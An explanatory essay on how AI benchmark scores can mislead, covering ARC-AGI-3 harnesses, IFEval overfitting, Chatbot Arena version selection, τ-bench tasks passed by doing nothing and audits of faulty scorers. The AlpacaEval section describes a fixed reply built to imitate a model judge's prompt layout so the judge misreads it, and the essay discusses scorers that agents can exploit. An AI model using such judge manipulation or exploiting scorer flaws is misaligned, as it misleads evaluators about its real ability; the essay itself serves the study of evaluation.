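Before the launch, the foundation hired researchers to build harnesses while they could see only three public games, LS20, FT09 and VC33. It then tested the harnesses on the full public set. The best-documented one came from a team at Duke University and let a model write Python code to search the record of its past moves. It solved all three original games in about as many actions as people needed.

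In a variant of the game TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without the harness and 97.1% with it, but in BP35 it scored 0.0% either way. The foundation concluded that a harness's performance on games its builders have seen does not carry over to unseen ones.

These two results don't fully support that conclusion. TR87 was not one of the three games available to the researchers, so the harness did help on at least one unfamiliar game. Opus 4.6 may have been too weak for BP35 with any harness. A better test would compare average scores on the three original games and the 22 others, with and without the harness. The results do show that Opus 4.6 could read the grids and play well once it had the right support, even though it had scored zero without it.

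### One model, three scores

OpenAI was similarly surprised when GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, scored only 7.8% on the semi-private games. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes the low score partly to memory. After every move, the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning and kept only the moves and some brief notes. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, it also dropped the oldest messages. The model therefore had to work out the game again on each turn and gradually lost its record of what it had tried.

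OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the cut-off with compaction, which summarises a long conversation. Both are normal settings in ChatGPT and Codex. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI changed both settings together, so the result doesn't show how much each one contributed. Neither setting contains information about the games, so changing them was not hand-engineering.

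A more elaborate harness, Schema, did much better. Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe it in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. Schema has a model write down the rules of each game as a program, check the program's predictions against what happens, correct it, and use it to plan moves.

| Harness for GPT-5.6 Sol | Score on the public games |
|---|---|
| Official | 13.3% |
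| Retained reasoning and compaction | 38.3% |
| Schema | 95.35% |

The Schema figure is somewhat inflated because Zeng and colleagues reran any game with a first score below 80, using a higher reasoning setting, and kept the better result. Suppose a model is equally likely to score 60 or 100 on a game. Its average is 80, but this rule would raise it to 90 even if the second attempt used the same setting. Still, the better of two scores can't exceed their sum, so at least one setting must have averaged 48% or more across the 25 games.

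Schema also contains a human idea about how to play, which is to write the game's rules as a program. This works well when the rules are exact and never change, as in these games. The harness can benefit from its developers' knowledge of the whole family of games without containing a solution to any one of them.

### Results up to December 2026

Scores on the semi-private games rose very quickly. At launch, the best model scored 0.50%. The table shows how far later models had come, and how much their scores still depended on the harness:

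| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (March) | 0.50% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra, best runs | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |

The Provider Adapter lets a model use the memory features its developer designed, such as retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize now reports scores for both harnesses. The figures for GPT-6 Astra come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports most of those for the last three models. The 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2 comes from ARC Prize's *Results*. It is presumably a Provider Adapter score, because the same list shows adapter scores for the other two models.

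The choice of harness changes which model scores highest. With the Standard harness, Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points, and Gemini 4 Argon is far behind. With the adapters, GPT-6.2 Astra leads and all three are within 2.5 points. The gap narrows partly because of a ceiling effect, since models that solve nearly everything can't differ by much. But Gemini 4 Argon gains 48 points and Claude Fable 5.2 only 16 or 17, so the Standard harness lowers some models' scores much more than others'.

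The detailed results for GPT-6 Astra suggest why. With the Standard harness, its score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on how much reasoning it was set to do, but with the adapter it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every setting. A model that keeps its earlier reasoning seems to need much less new reasoning on each turn. The adapter runs were also cheaper at every setting. ARC Prize ran each setting only once, which is understandable when a run cost between $17,000 and $50,000. The small differences between adapter scores therefore mean little.

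With the adapter and maximum reasoning, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after AI could complete the games.

Entrants in the annual contest may build systems especially for ARC-AGI-3, but they must publish their code and work within a tight computing limit. In the 2025 preview contest, the winner scored 12.58% on three hidden games with a small network that learned which actions would change the screen. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs, the company behind that entry, won in 2026 with 72.56%. This is good evidence of progress on new games of the ARC-AGI-3 type, but the score also reflects what the developers knew about that type.

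### Pokémon as a test of models

Pokémon games have become a popular way to show what a language model can do over many hours. The results are much harder to interpret than those from ARC-AGI-3 because every detail of the games is public, so a developer can build maps, hints and routines for them.

*SpeedrunBench* (2026) compares models by how many frames of Pokémon Blue they need to win the first badge:

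| Player | Frames to the first badge |
|---|---|
| Human world record | about 40,435 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 160,021 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 283,474 |
| Grok 4.6 | 477,140 |

A fourth model, Kimi K3, got stuck early and never won the badge. Counting frames reveals a threefold difference between models. Recording only whether each model won the badge would miss this difference. But the comparison keeps the harness fixed, so it doesn't show whether a better map or memory would help Grok 4.6 more than switching to Opus 5.

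Other developers have removed the help instead of measuring it. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol finished Pokémon FireRed with a harness that gave it only the screen. Karten's *Continual Harness* describes an agent that began Pokémon Red and Emerald with no memory and no hand-made tools, and reached early and middle milestones by writing its own.

A win from the screen alone is better evidence of the model's skill than a win with a developer's map and pathfinder, but it is still poor evidence that the model can work out an unstated goal. People have published many guides to Pokémon, and a model trained on them doesn't have to infer from play that it should collect badges. ARC-AGI-3 avoids this problem by using unfamiliar games.

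### When the model writes the harness

Agents can now produce the kind of code that used to be a sign of hand-engineering. GPT-6 Astra wrote its own harness when it won NetHack, and it did something similar in ARC-AGI-3 when ARC Prize let it run code in a harness called PRO-LONG. In TU93, a maze-like game with guards, it first wrote a program to navigate the maze, then added one for combat and another to predict where patrols would move. A fourth program checked the model's predictions against what it observed in the game.

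GPT-6 Astra's finished code is as specific as KAIROS's waterfall routine and would be as useless in a different game. Someone reading only the code might think a developer who knew the game wrote it. But GPT-6 Astra wrote it after encountering the game, and wrote other tools for other games in the same way. Because this method works unchanged from one game to the next, it counts as general learning.

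One objection is that the model's network is the same after the game as before, so if someone deletes the files, the model has to start again. This matters for a system that should improve over months of use, but it matters less for a test of whether an agent can work out an unfamiliar task, because the programs contain knowledge that the agent did not have when it started.

A stronger objection is that people still design the process. Schema's developers decided that a model should write down a game's rules and test them. Karten's harness comes with a procedure for storing memories, writing skills and revising the agent's own prompt. A developer could also choose a procedure because it works well on public games of the same type. These choices are much more general than a list of stages for building a waterfall, but they still draw on human knowledge.

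Code also gives an agent abilities that ARC Prize's human testers did not have. The testers could not run programs or take notes, so ARC Prize treats the PRO-LONG results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. The scoring formula adds to this advantage because it doesn't count searching through possible moves inside a program as taking actions.

It is most useful to check when knowledge entered the harness. Agno, which makes software for agents, gave Gemini 3.7 Flash notes that GPT-5.6 had built up through its own play. Flash's score on ARC-AGI-3 games rose from 37.33 to 96.42, and it wrote about a third as much text per game. No person wrote those notes, but Flash did not discover their contents itself. A contest could apply the same rule to people and machines by counting anything in the harness before the agent's first move as prior knowledge and anything the agent adds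 afterwards as learned.

Even code written at the right time can be a shortcut if it exploits regularities in how the test runs, the problem *Bad Genius* described. To detect this, an inspector would need to read what the agent wrote or run the same method on a test with a different procedure.

### Testing a product or testing a model

OpenAI argues for testing models with the settings that customers use. People who use ChatGPT or Codex get retained reasoning and compaction, so a score without them understates what the product can do. The same argument supports task-specific harnesses when the task is known. A company that wanted an agent only for WebArena's six websites would learn what it needed from STeP's score.

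ARC Prize favors a minimal harness because it wants to know how well a model handles problems that nobody prepared it for. A score achieved with a specially designed harness partly reflects the intelligence of the harness's designers. The foundation also thinks a future AI with general intelligence should manage with nothing but its own notes.

Both arguments are reasonable, but they don't apply equally to every kind of help. Retained reasoning is part of how OpenAI's models normally work, so removing it mainly measures how well they perform without it. A hint about the goal, however, gives away part of the answer. It is therefore sensible for a benchmark about intent to allow harnesses that provide general support, but not ones that supply knowledge of the task.

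Chollet takes a similar position. The Decoder reports that he accepts different settings for different companies' models as long as the settings and costs are clear, though he concedes that this may make comparisons less equal.

### What a common harness misses

A common-harness leaderboard runs every model with the same prompt, tools and memory, so differences in score must come from the models or from chance. This prevents some misleading comparisons. For example, after OpenAI published its 38.3%, The Decoder compared it with 30.2% for Claude Opus 5, but the two scores probably came from different sets of games and different harnesses. The Decoder wrote that Opus 5 had quadrupled the previous record, which fits only the 7.8% on the semi-private games, while OpenAI's figure was for the public games and used a different harness.

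The same harness does not suit every model equally well, as the December results show. A leaderboard with one harness measures how good each model is with that harness, and the ranking may change with another. Testing several models with several harnesses would show whether it does, but it multiplies the cost. ARC Prize's two columns are a compromise, and in the second, each company's adapter works differently, so the models do not share a common harness.

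A common harness also can't control what happens on the company's side. The *ARC-AGI-3* report acknowledges that a model could be using tools behind its interface without outsiders knowing. Useful harness techniques also tend to move to the company's side. Outsiders first got GPT-3 to reason step by step by asking it to, and OpenAI later built a version of this technique into its o1 model. After that, the same technique would count as part of the model on a leaderboard.

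It also does not show how developers trained the model. While testing Gemini 3 on ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize noticed that the model's reasoning used the correct numbers for the puzzles' colours, although the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor the numbering. The model had evidently seen a lot of ARC material in training. Developers can also train a model on thousands of games similar to those in a benchmark, which can give it knowledge of that type of game without any hints in the harness.

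ARC Prize watches the gap between public and semi-private scores because a narrowing gap may mean that developers have fitted their models to the hidden games. Interpreting the gap requires knowing which set is harder, but the technical report describes the public games as easier, while the current testing policy describes them as harder. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, which fits the technical report's description, but one model's scores aren't enough to settle the question.

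## Are written tests of instruction-following open to the same shortcuts?

Written tests are open to the same shortcuts, although developers rarely need to write task-specific code to take them. More often, they train a model on the kinds of instruction a test contains, or the test's scoring is faulty. In 2025, leading models scored over 80% on IFEval, a popular test, but below 50% on new kinds of instruction, which suggests that part of their skill was specific to the test. Two other well-known cases show only faulty scoring. A fixed reply earned a win rate of 86.5% without answering any question, and an agent passed 38% of airline tasks by doing nothing.

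### Four ways to score an answer

Written tests give a language model instructions in ordinary language and score the result in one of four ways:

- A program checks constraints stated in the instruction, such as a word limit.
- Another language model acts as the judge and compares the answer with a second model's answer.
- People vote for the better of two answers without knowing which models wrote them.
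- A program inspects the final state of a simulated service, for example to see whether an airline's database contains the right booking.

Programs can grade answers cheaply and consistently, but they check only what someone thought to include. People and model judges can consider the whole answer, including whether it meets expectations that weren't stated in the instruction, but they have their own biases.

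### Three causes of a misleading score

Suppose a test asks for a summary of a letter in at most 100 words, without the word "regret". A program counts the words and searches for "regret". A high score could mislead for three reasons:

- Hand-engineering: the developer adds code that cuts every answer off after 100 words and deletes the banned word.
- Training aimed at the test: the developer trains the model on thousands of requests with word limits and banned words. The model handles these well but may still fail when someone asks for exactly three questions.
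- Faulty scoring: the program passes an empty answer, because it is short and doesn't contain "regret".

An investigator can read or remove added code, such as STeP's web procedures. Training leaves no such code, so the investigator has to test the model on kinds of request it did not practise. New requests don't expose the faulty scoring program, because an empty answer also satisfies a different word limit or banned word. The organisers have to repair the program and score the same answers again.

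### Constraints that a program can check

IFEval has 541 prompts with one to three constraints each, according to *LIFT* (2026), which introduces a newer benchmark. The constraints come from 25 templates, and a short Python function checks each one. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, report that some models with only 2 billion parameters scored over 80% on IFEval.

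Many developers had trained their models for this kind of test. The developers of Nemotron-4, for example, generated training data by adding IFEval's types of constraint to artificial instructions. To find out how much of the skill was general, Pyatkin and colleagues built IFBench, which has 300 prompts and 58 new types of constraint. One requires a response to contain two statements for every question. They added the constraints to unpublished requests from real users, so a model could not have seen the requests or the constraints in training. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, two leading models at the time, scored below 50%.

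Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models had overfitted to IFEval's constraints. They are probably right, but the gap between scores on IFEval and scores on their new constraints overstates the overfitting. They also chose the new constraints to be challenging, so even a model with a perfectly general skill would score lower on them.

Another of their experiments avoids most of this problem by changing only the numbers in familiar constraints. They trained one model with upper limits of 20 to 40 sentences, for example, and then tested it with limits of 1 to 20. It consistently scored lower than a model trained on the test's range. A third model, trained on a wider range that included the test's, did as well as the second or better. So even within one type of constraint, part of what a model learned depended on its training examples.

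### What narrowed the gap

Pyatkin and colleagues then trained models on a wider variety of constraints. They wrote 29 more types, none of which appear in IFBench, and combined them with IFEval's 25. The checking functions supplied the reward for reinforcement learning. These are the percentages before and after training:

| Model | IFEval before | IFEval after | IFBench before | IFBench after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
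| Tülu 3 | 81.1 | 92.2 | 25.2 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5 | 74.7 | 89.1 | 31.3 | 45.9 |
| OLMo 2 | 61.7 | 74.5 | 16.7 | 44.6 |

The IFEval gains are weak evidence of general learning, because the models practised IFEval's own types of constraint. The IFBench gains are much better evidence, and they are at least as large for all three models. (The paper's introduction gives Tülu 3 a final IFBench score of 45.9%, but the detailed results give that figure to Qwen2.5.)

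Training on a variety of constraints seems to have mattered more than practicing the ones in IFEval, the older test. Adding more of IFEval's constraints to the training improved IFEval scores but had less effect on IFBench scores. Models also did better on both tests when they trained on up to five or six constraints at once, although neither test combines more than three.

As a side effect, the training taught the model to put the constraints ahead of the request itself, which matters for a test of intent. In an example from Pyatkin and colleagues, one model was asked to solve a maths problem about a flower shop and to include certain keywords and highlighted sections. It repeated the keywords over and over and did not solve the problem. After training, Tülu 3's score on AlpacaEval, a test of general answer quality, fell from 33.5 to 21.3.

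As a remedy, they added a reward model that scored how good the whole answer was. If $V$ is the reward from the checking functions and $S$ is the reward model's score, the new reward is

$$F = \begin{cases} V + 1 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S > 7 \\ V - 0.5 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S \le 7 \\ V & \text{if } V \le 0 \end{cases}$$

If satisfying the constraints scores 1, a good answer that satisfies them now scores 2 and a list of keywords scores 0.5. This brought AlpacaEval back up to 31.6, but IFBench dropped to 30%, so the model kept only about a quarter of its original gain. The second run may also have been shorter, at 1,100 steps instead of the usual 2,000 or so. So far, training on the checkers has made models better at following unfamiliar constraints but somewhat worse at the rest of what the user wanted.

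IFBench can lose its value in the same way as IFEval. The 29 training constraints and their checkers are public, and developers can write new constraints that resemble the 58 in the test.

### A fixed reply that beats real models

AlpacaEval 2.0 tests models on 805 instructions. For each one, the judge, a version of GPT-4, chooses between the tested model's answer and a reference answer. A model's win rate is the percentage of these comparisons it wins.

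Model judges tend to prefer long answers, so a developer can raise a win rate by making a model wordier. AlpacaEval later added a length-controlled win rate, which estimates how often a model would win if both answers were equally long. The bias is a fault in the scorer, but it can also change the models, because a developer who keeps whichever version scores best will end up with one that writes more than people want.

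Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, tested the judge more severely. They entered programs that gave the same reply to every instruction, whatever it asked. These are their results, with the best verified entry on the leaderboard for comparison:

| Entry | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Replies that praised themselves or asked to win | – | under 1% |
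| Reply that imitated the judge's format | 59.5% | 76.8% |
| The same reply, improved by automatic search | 76.9% | 86.5% |
| Best verified entry in October 2024 | 51.3% | 57.5% |

Plain persuasion had little effect on the judge. The judge receives its instructions, the user's request and both answers as one piece of text. The winning reply imitated the layout of that text, so the judge treated part of an answer as the comparison it had to make.

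The length correction was meant to fix one bias, but it increased the reward for exploiting another weakness. Because the reply was short, the correction added 17 percentage points to the first version's win rate and almost 10 to the second's.

Keeping the questions secret would not have helped either. Zheng and colleagues assumed they could not see AlpacaEval's instructions and developed the reply on a different, public set. The reply still worked because it didn't depend on the questions.

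The result shows that one judge could not reliably separate the text it was judging from its own instructions. It does not show that any model lost generality, because no model produced the answers. The judge dates from 2023, so the same reply may not work on current judges. Anyone who read a few of the answers would have spotted the trick at once, but Zheng and colleagues warn that a language model could write versions that are harder to notice.

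Later work has mostly tried to limit what a judge can decide. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) asks designers for evidence that a judge is accurate, consistent and hard to manipulate. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) describes Tool-Veritas, a benchmark that first uses ordinary code to check facts, such as whether the agent created a file. A model judge then assesses matters like the tone of a message, but it can't overrule a failed check. The benchmark's verdicts agreed with experts 95.5% of the time. This approach suits tasks that leave something to inspect. It is less useful for a request such as "explain this poem", where the judge still has to assess nearly everything.

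### Choosing the best of many variants

On Chatbot Arena, a website run by LMArena, visitors type any question they like, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into ratings, much as TrueSkill did for BASALT.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies tested many private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and published a score for only one. Meta tested 27 in the month before it released Llama 4. Most of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose own models compete on the site.

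To measure the advantage, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. The margin of error on each score was about 21 points, so a difference of 17 is ordinary noise. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* makes this point as an objection, but a company that may choose its best score can profit from noise. If each copy's score has a standard error $\sigma$ of about 11 points, the better of two is on average

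$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\pi}} \approx 6$$

points too high. The best of 27 identical copies would be about 22 points too high.

LMArena replies that this advantage fades because visitors keep voting after the release. By its calculation, a company that tests 50 versions gains about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and the gain then shrinks towards zero. It also says its policy on private tests has been public since March 2024 and that any company may use them. It dismisses a simulation in which private testing added around 100 points, because the researchers chose the spread between versions arbitrarily. That criticism is fair, and the test with real copies is better evidence.

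Fresh votes remove luck, but not real differences between versions. Singh and colleagues also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097. That gap is about 2.2 standard errors, so it probably reflects a real difference in how much voters liked them. LMArena regards finding the better version as a useful service, and it is useful if voters want what the model's eventual users want. Otherwise, the model's developer has only selected the version that does better on the test.

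Meta trained its Llama 4 entry in the arena for the test, although the votes may still have been accurate. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the arena's operators called the entry "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and said Meta should have made this clearer. They then added the version that people could download.

Singh and colleagues also examined what a company could gain from the questions that visitors ask. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on three data mixtures containing 0%, 30% or 70% arena conversations. Its win rate against another small model on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult arena questions, rose from 23.5% to 42.7% and then 49.9%. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, did not improve.

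LMArena points out that ArenaHard uses a model as the judge instead of human votes, so the result does not show a gain in the arena itself. The comparison with MMLU is also weak evidence of lost generality, because practice at conversation would teach a model few new facts. A better comparison would use conversations from people who don't use the arena. The experiment does show that familiarity with this audience's questions helps. Those questions are also less varied than the open format suggests, since 7.3% of the ones from December 2024 came up again word for word in January.

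These two problems need different remedies. Singh and colleagues propose dealing with selection by publishing every score and limiting each company to about three private versions at a time. LMArena planned a milder change. If a company had tested more than ten versions, the released model's score would be "provisional" until it had 2,000 new votes. Willison was disappointed that the arena's first response did not address companies that pick their best score and withdraw the rest. None of these rules prevents a company from training for the arena's audience. Preventing that would take a second group of voters with different questions.

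### Passing by doing nothing

τ-bench tests whether an agent can serve customers of a simulated shop or airline. Another language model plays the customer, and the agent has to follow the company's policy while it looks up records and changes them. The benchmark then compares the final database with the expected one and, for some tasks, searches the agent's messages for required text.

Some customers ask for things the policy forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse, which leaves the database unchanged. Zhu and colleagues noticed that an agent that never replied or used a tool would also leave it unchanged. Such an agent passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the shop tasks. On the airline tasks, it beat an agent based on GPT-4o, which scored about 35%.

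Learning when to refuse is part of learning what a company wants, so these tasks belong in the benchmark. But the company doesn't want an agent that stays silent, since the customer still needs an answer. The comparison is at least partly fair to GPT-4o. An agent that refused every forbidden request would have scored at least 38%, and GPT-4o scored lower, so it must have failed some of the tasks that required no changes.

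Tasks that an agent can pass by doing nothing make every other score hard to interpret. Suppose an agent scores 60% on the airline tasks, including the 38% that the silent agent passes. The other 22 percentage points come from the 62% of tasks that require action, so the agent has completed about 35% of those tasks.

Grading by text search caused a smaller problem. In 2% of airline tasks and 3.6% of shop tasks, an agent could pass by printing the entire database, because the database contained the required text. Zhu and colleagues recommend designing tasks that an agent can't pass by guessing or by listing every possible answer, and reporting the scores of trivial agents for comparison.

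Other faults lowered scores. Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, original)* page lists known errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, and *τ-bench (airline, clean)* describes a version with the other 26. Some answer keys required a cancellation that the policy prohibited. *SABER* (2025), which came with its own corrected version of the benchmark, gives the example of a customer who asks to pay "with the credit card" but has several on file. An agent that asks which card to use is doing what a person would want. Sierra, which developed τ-bench, has since incorporated many corrections from outside users.

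### What the 2026 audits found

Corrections have not removed the problem. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) examined 146 tasks in τ²-bench, τ-bench's successor. In 33 of them, the scorer accepted a nearly correct but wrong attempt. In another 24, an agent that did nothing passed the database comparison, although τ²-bench has other checks that might catch it.

Scorers also reject good work. Vaghasiya and colleagues had experts review 496 attempts on four benchmarks for agents that use tools, including τ²-bench. The experts disagreed with 92 of the official verdicts, some of which were too harsh and some too lenient. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) reports that 15.3% of 150 recorded failures were not the agent's fault. That audit covered only failures, so it could not find undeserved passes.

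Model judges added another source of error. Vaghasiya and colleagues evaluated one unchanged agent 23 times on LiveMCPBench, which relies on a model judge, and got scores from 57.9% to 76.8%. A developer could gain almost 19 points by reporting the best run rather than the worst, without improving the agent or training it for the test.

Sometimes the simulated service is at fault. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026) found a medical benchmark in which a tool for updating patient records returns a success message without changing the record. The scorer accepts that message as evidence of the update. One of two faulty tools they found in τ²-bench adds mobile data to a suspended phone line, although its description says the line must be active. No reference solution triggers the fault in either τ²-bench tool, so there is no evidence that these faults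 have affected published scores.

*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest audit, in which Claude Opus 4.7 checked 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks and reported major flaws in 25.7% of the tasks. It reported major flaws in 20.6% of the tasks for agents and tool use, and 42.2% of those for safety and alignment. These are rough estimates because the auditor makes mistakes. When an earlier model audited Terminal-Bench 2, only 58% of its findings closely matched repairs by the benchmark's maintainers, although their list of repairs was incomplete.

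A faulty scorer can give agents the wrong scores and still rank them correctly. *Benchmarks as Software* describes repairs to 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents that work through a command line. Scores rose by up to 12 percentage points, but the order of the 19 agents hardly changed. This may not hold for other benchmarks, since Wang and colleagues found that removing flawed tasks changed some rankings.

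Designers can catch many of these faults before they publish a benchmark. Zhang and colleagues run each scorer on attempts whose quality they already know. The scorer must accept a correct solution, reject wrong ones and give the same verdicts three times. They also delete the scorer's checks one at a time. If deleting a check changes no verdict, either the check is useless or the test attempts are too easy. Only 89 of the 146 τ²-bench tasks passed.

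Another method is to repeatedly search for exploits and fix them. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) reports at least one major scoring flaw in each of ten agent benchmarks. On the benchmarks whose basic design was sound, repairs brought the share of exploitable tasks below 10% within three rounds.

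## Does a hand-engineered win mean the benchmark has failed?

A benchmark still has some value after a hand-engineered win, but people can conclude less from its scores. BASALT's results show which agents did its four Minecraft tasks best, but not which were best at learning what people want, because the winning teams worked out much of that themselves and wrote it into their code. Whether this counts as a failure depends on what the benchmark was for, and the people who organised and won these contests disagreed about that.

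### What construct validity means

Psychologists can't measure personality or intelligence directly, as people measure length with a ruler, so they write tests and then have to argue that the tests measure the right thing. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out this problem in 1955 under the name construct validity.

Validity is different from reliability, which *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory behind AI evaluations, describes as getting consistent results that others can replicate. BASALT's organisers were checking reliability when they retrained the leading agents and found that they behaved as before. A script can be extremely reliable because it does the same thing every time, but this doesn't help show that the agent learned anything.

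*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) describes a social science framework that separates four levels, in order: a vague background concept, the precise version of it that a test is meant to measure, the test, and the resulting measurements. In BASALT, the background concept is doing what people want. The test consists of the four tasks, the judges and the rating system, and KAIROS's average of 0.67 is one of the measurements.

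BASALT's precise concept is harder to identify because the organisers had two in mind. One was completing a task that has no reward function, and the other was learning from human feedback how to complete it. In their proposal, Shah and colleagues assumed that good performance would require teams to use and improve methods of learning from feedback. If so, a single score would measure both. KAIROS and GoUp showed that the assumption did not hold for winning. It might still hold for human-level performance, which no agent reached.

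### From a score to a claim

*When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) follows the measurement theorists Michael Kane and Samuel Messick in treating validity as a property of a particular interpretation of a score, not of the test. On this view, BASALT can be called valid or invalid only with respect to a stated conclusion. A validity argument lists the claims that lead from the score to that conclusion, and each claim needs its own evidence.

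| Claim about the winner | Evidence it needs | After a scripted win |
|---|---|---|
| It did these tasks better than its rivals | Enough careful judgements, in worlds the developers had not seen | Stands |
| It would do well on similar tasks, such as building a fountain | Tests on tasks the developers had not seen | Fails for the scripted parts |
| It can learn what people want | Behaviour that changes when people ask for something else | Has almost no support |
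| It would be useful in deployment | Tests under the conditions of real use | Needs separate evidence |

The claim about performance on the four tasks has the usual statistical uncertainty. For example, KAIROS's win was less certain than GoUp's because it was narrow, not because of how its developers had built the agent.

A script weakens the claim about similar tasks, because KAIROS's waterfall agent would look for a mountain top even if someone asked for a fountain in a village square. The MAGICAL experiments showed that learned agents don't automatically handle similar tasks either. BASALT didn't test any agent on an unfamiliar task, so its scores don't show whether the claim holds, even for a team like obsidian, which relied on imitation.

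Every entry's usefulness in deployment is uncertain. Shah and colleagues noted that judges might overlook something important or overvalue something trivial. They didn't consider this a major problem for a contest, where teams should aim to please the judges, but acknowledged that real applications would need judgements that reflect actual value.

More evidence for one claim can't make up for a lack of evidence for another. Reynolds quotes Kane's version of the saying that a chain is only as strong as its weakest link. Ten thousand more comparisons between KAIROS and obsidian would settle which did the tasks better, but they wouldn't help answer the question about learning.

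Good evidence from one study may also not support the findings of another. Reynolds gives the example of companies that advertised their legal research tools as free of invented information because of how the tools worked. A later evaluation found invented information in the answers to more than 17% of queries. Even if a benchmark of legal questions and a study of lawyers using such a tool are both sound, the benchmark may not support the study's findings, because the tool, the questions and the amount of human checking may all differ.

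Sometimes a buyer doesn't need the benchmark. A restaurant that wants a robot to clear tables can test one on its own tables for a month. If the test goes well, the restaurant doesn't need to know whether the robot can learn intent.

### Two explanations for the same video

Reynolds uses a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman to explain why more testing of the same kind may not help. Every emerald examined so far is green. This fits the hypothesis that all emeralds are green, but it fits equally well with the hypothesis that emeralds are green if examined before a certain future date and blue otherwise. The two hypotheses differ only in what they predict about emeralds that nobody has examined yet.

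A BASALT video of an agent making a waterfall can also be explained in two ways. The agent may have learned from people that they wanted a waterfall, or a developer may have written a waterfall routine. Either agent would make a waterfall on every new mountain, so testing on more mountains would not show which explanation is right. The two agents would behave differently only when people wanted something other than a waterfall.

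Bayes' rule shows how much a win should change someone's mind when the code is secret. Let $L$ mean that an agent can learn intent, $N$ that it cannot, and $W$ that it wins:

$$\frac{P(L \mid W)}{P(N \mid W)} = \frac{P(L)}{P(N)} \times \frac{P(W \mid L)}{P(W \mid N)}$$

Suppose an observer initially gives an agent a 50% chance of having the ability. If agents with the ability win 20% of the time and strict rules limit other agents to 2%, a win raises that probability to 91%. If scripts are allowed and both kinds of agent win 20% of the time, a win leaves it at 50%. KAIROS and GoUp published their methods, so observers don't have to guess whether their agents have the ability.

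### Do the four tasks measure one ability?

Psychologists also check a test by comparing it with other tests. Tests that measure the same quality should rank people similarly (convergent validity), and tests that measure different qualities should agree less (discriminant validity). *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) applies this reasoning to language models, and it can also be applied to BASALT's tasks.

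If all four tasks measured the ability to learn intent, an agent that did well on one should tend to do well on the others. In 2021, the rank correlation between FindCave and MakeWaterfall scores was only 0.03 across the eleven entries, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship. Scores for the animal pen task had a correlation of 0.44 with cave scores and 0.55 with waterfall scores. In 2022, the correlation between cave and waterfall scores was 0.47 across the eleven teams and the baseline. With so few entries, any of these figures could arise by chance even if the true correlation were zero, so they neither confirm nor rule out a common ability.

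Shah and colleagues were pleased that each of the top three teams in 2021 did well on a different task, and said that this validated their choice of tasks. The result supports that choice if the aim was to cover a variety of skills, but is a reason to doubt it if the aim was to measure one general ability.

A test may legitimately combine things that don't vary together. Desai and colleagues mention the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborns. It combines five signs, and a baby can do well on one and badly on another. A total like this is a useful summary, but it doesn't measure any single ability.

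The 2022 scores may have mainly reflected basic skills rather than how well agents had learned human intent. According to Milani and colleagues, all the teams' agents could navigate the world, and they differed mostly in whether they could place blocks and act coherently. GoUp had scripted its block-placing.

### "Real designers know their task"

The BASALT organisers argue that real designers know their task in advance. This is convincing for a system with one fixed job, but less convincing for a Minecraft contest, because a waterfall in Minecraft has no practical use. The contest's value lies in what carries over to other problems. Shah and colleagues wrote in their proposal that they wanted to encourage general solutions over task-specific ones, so that the algorithms would transfer to the real world. Allowing any method was compatible with that aim only if general methods won.

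The argument also depends on what counts as the task. Shah and colleagues imagine a virtual assistant whose user, Alice, asks it to buy a diamond necklace without realising that she would then be unable to pay her rent. A human assistant would point this out before buying anything. The designers know that the virtual assistant's task is to follow instructions, but they can't list in advance what Alice will ask for or which requests she would regret. This is why Shah and colleagues want assistants to learn from people.

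Allowing scripts made it possible to show that hand-engineering could beat the learning methods teams managed to build. That result is useful evidence about the state of research in 2021 and 2022, even though it undermines the scores as a measure of learning.

### "A solution to a game has little use outside it"

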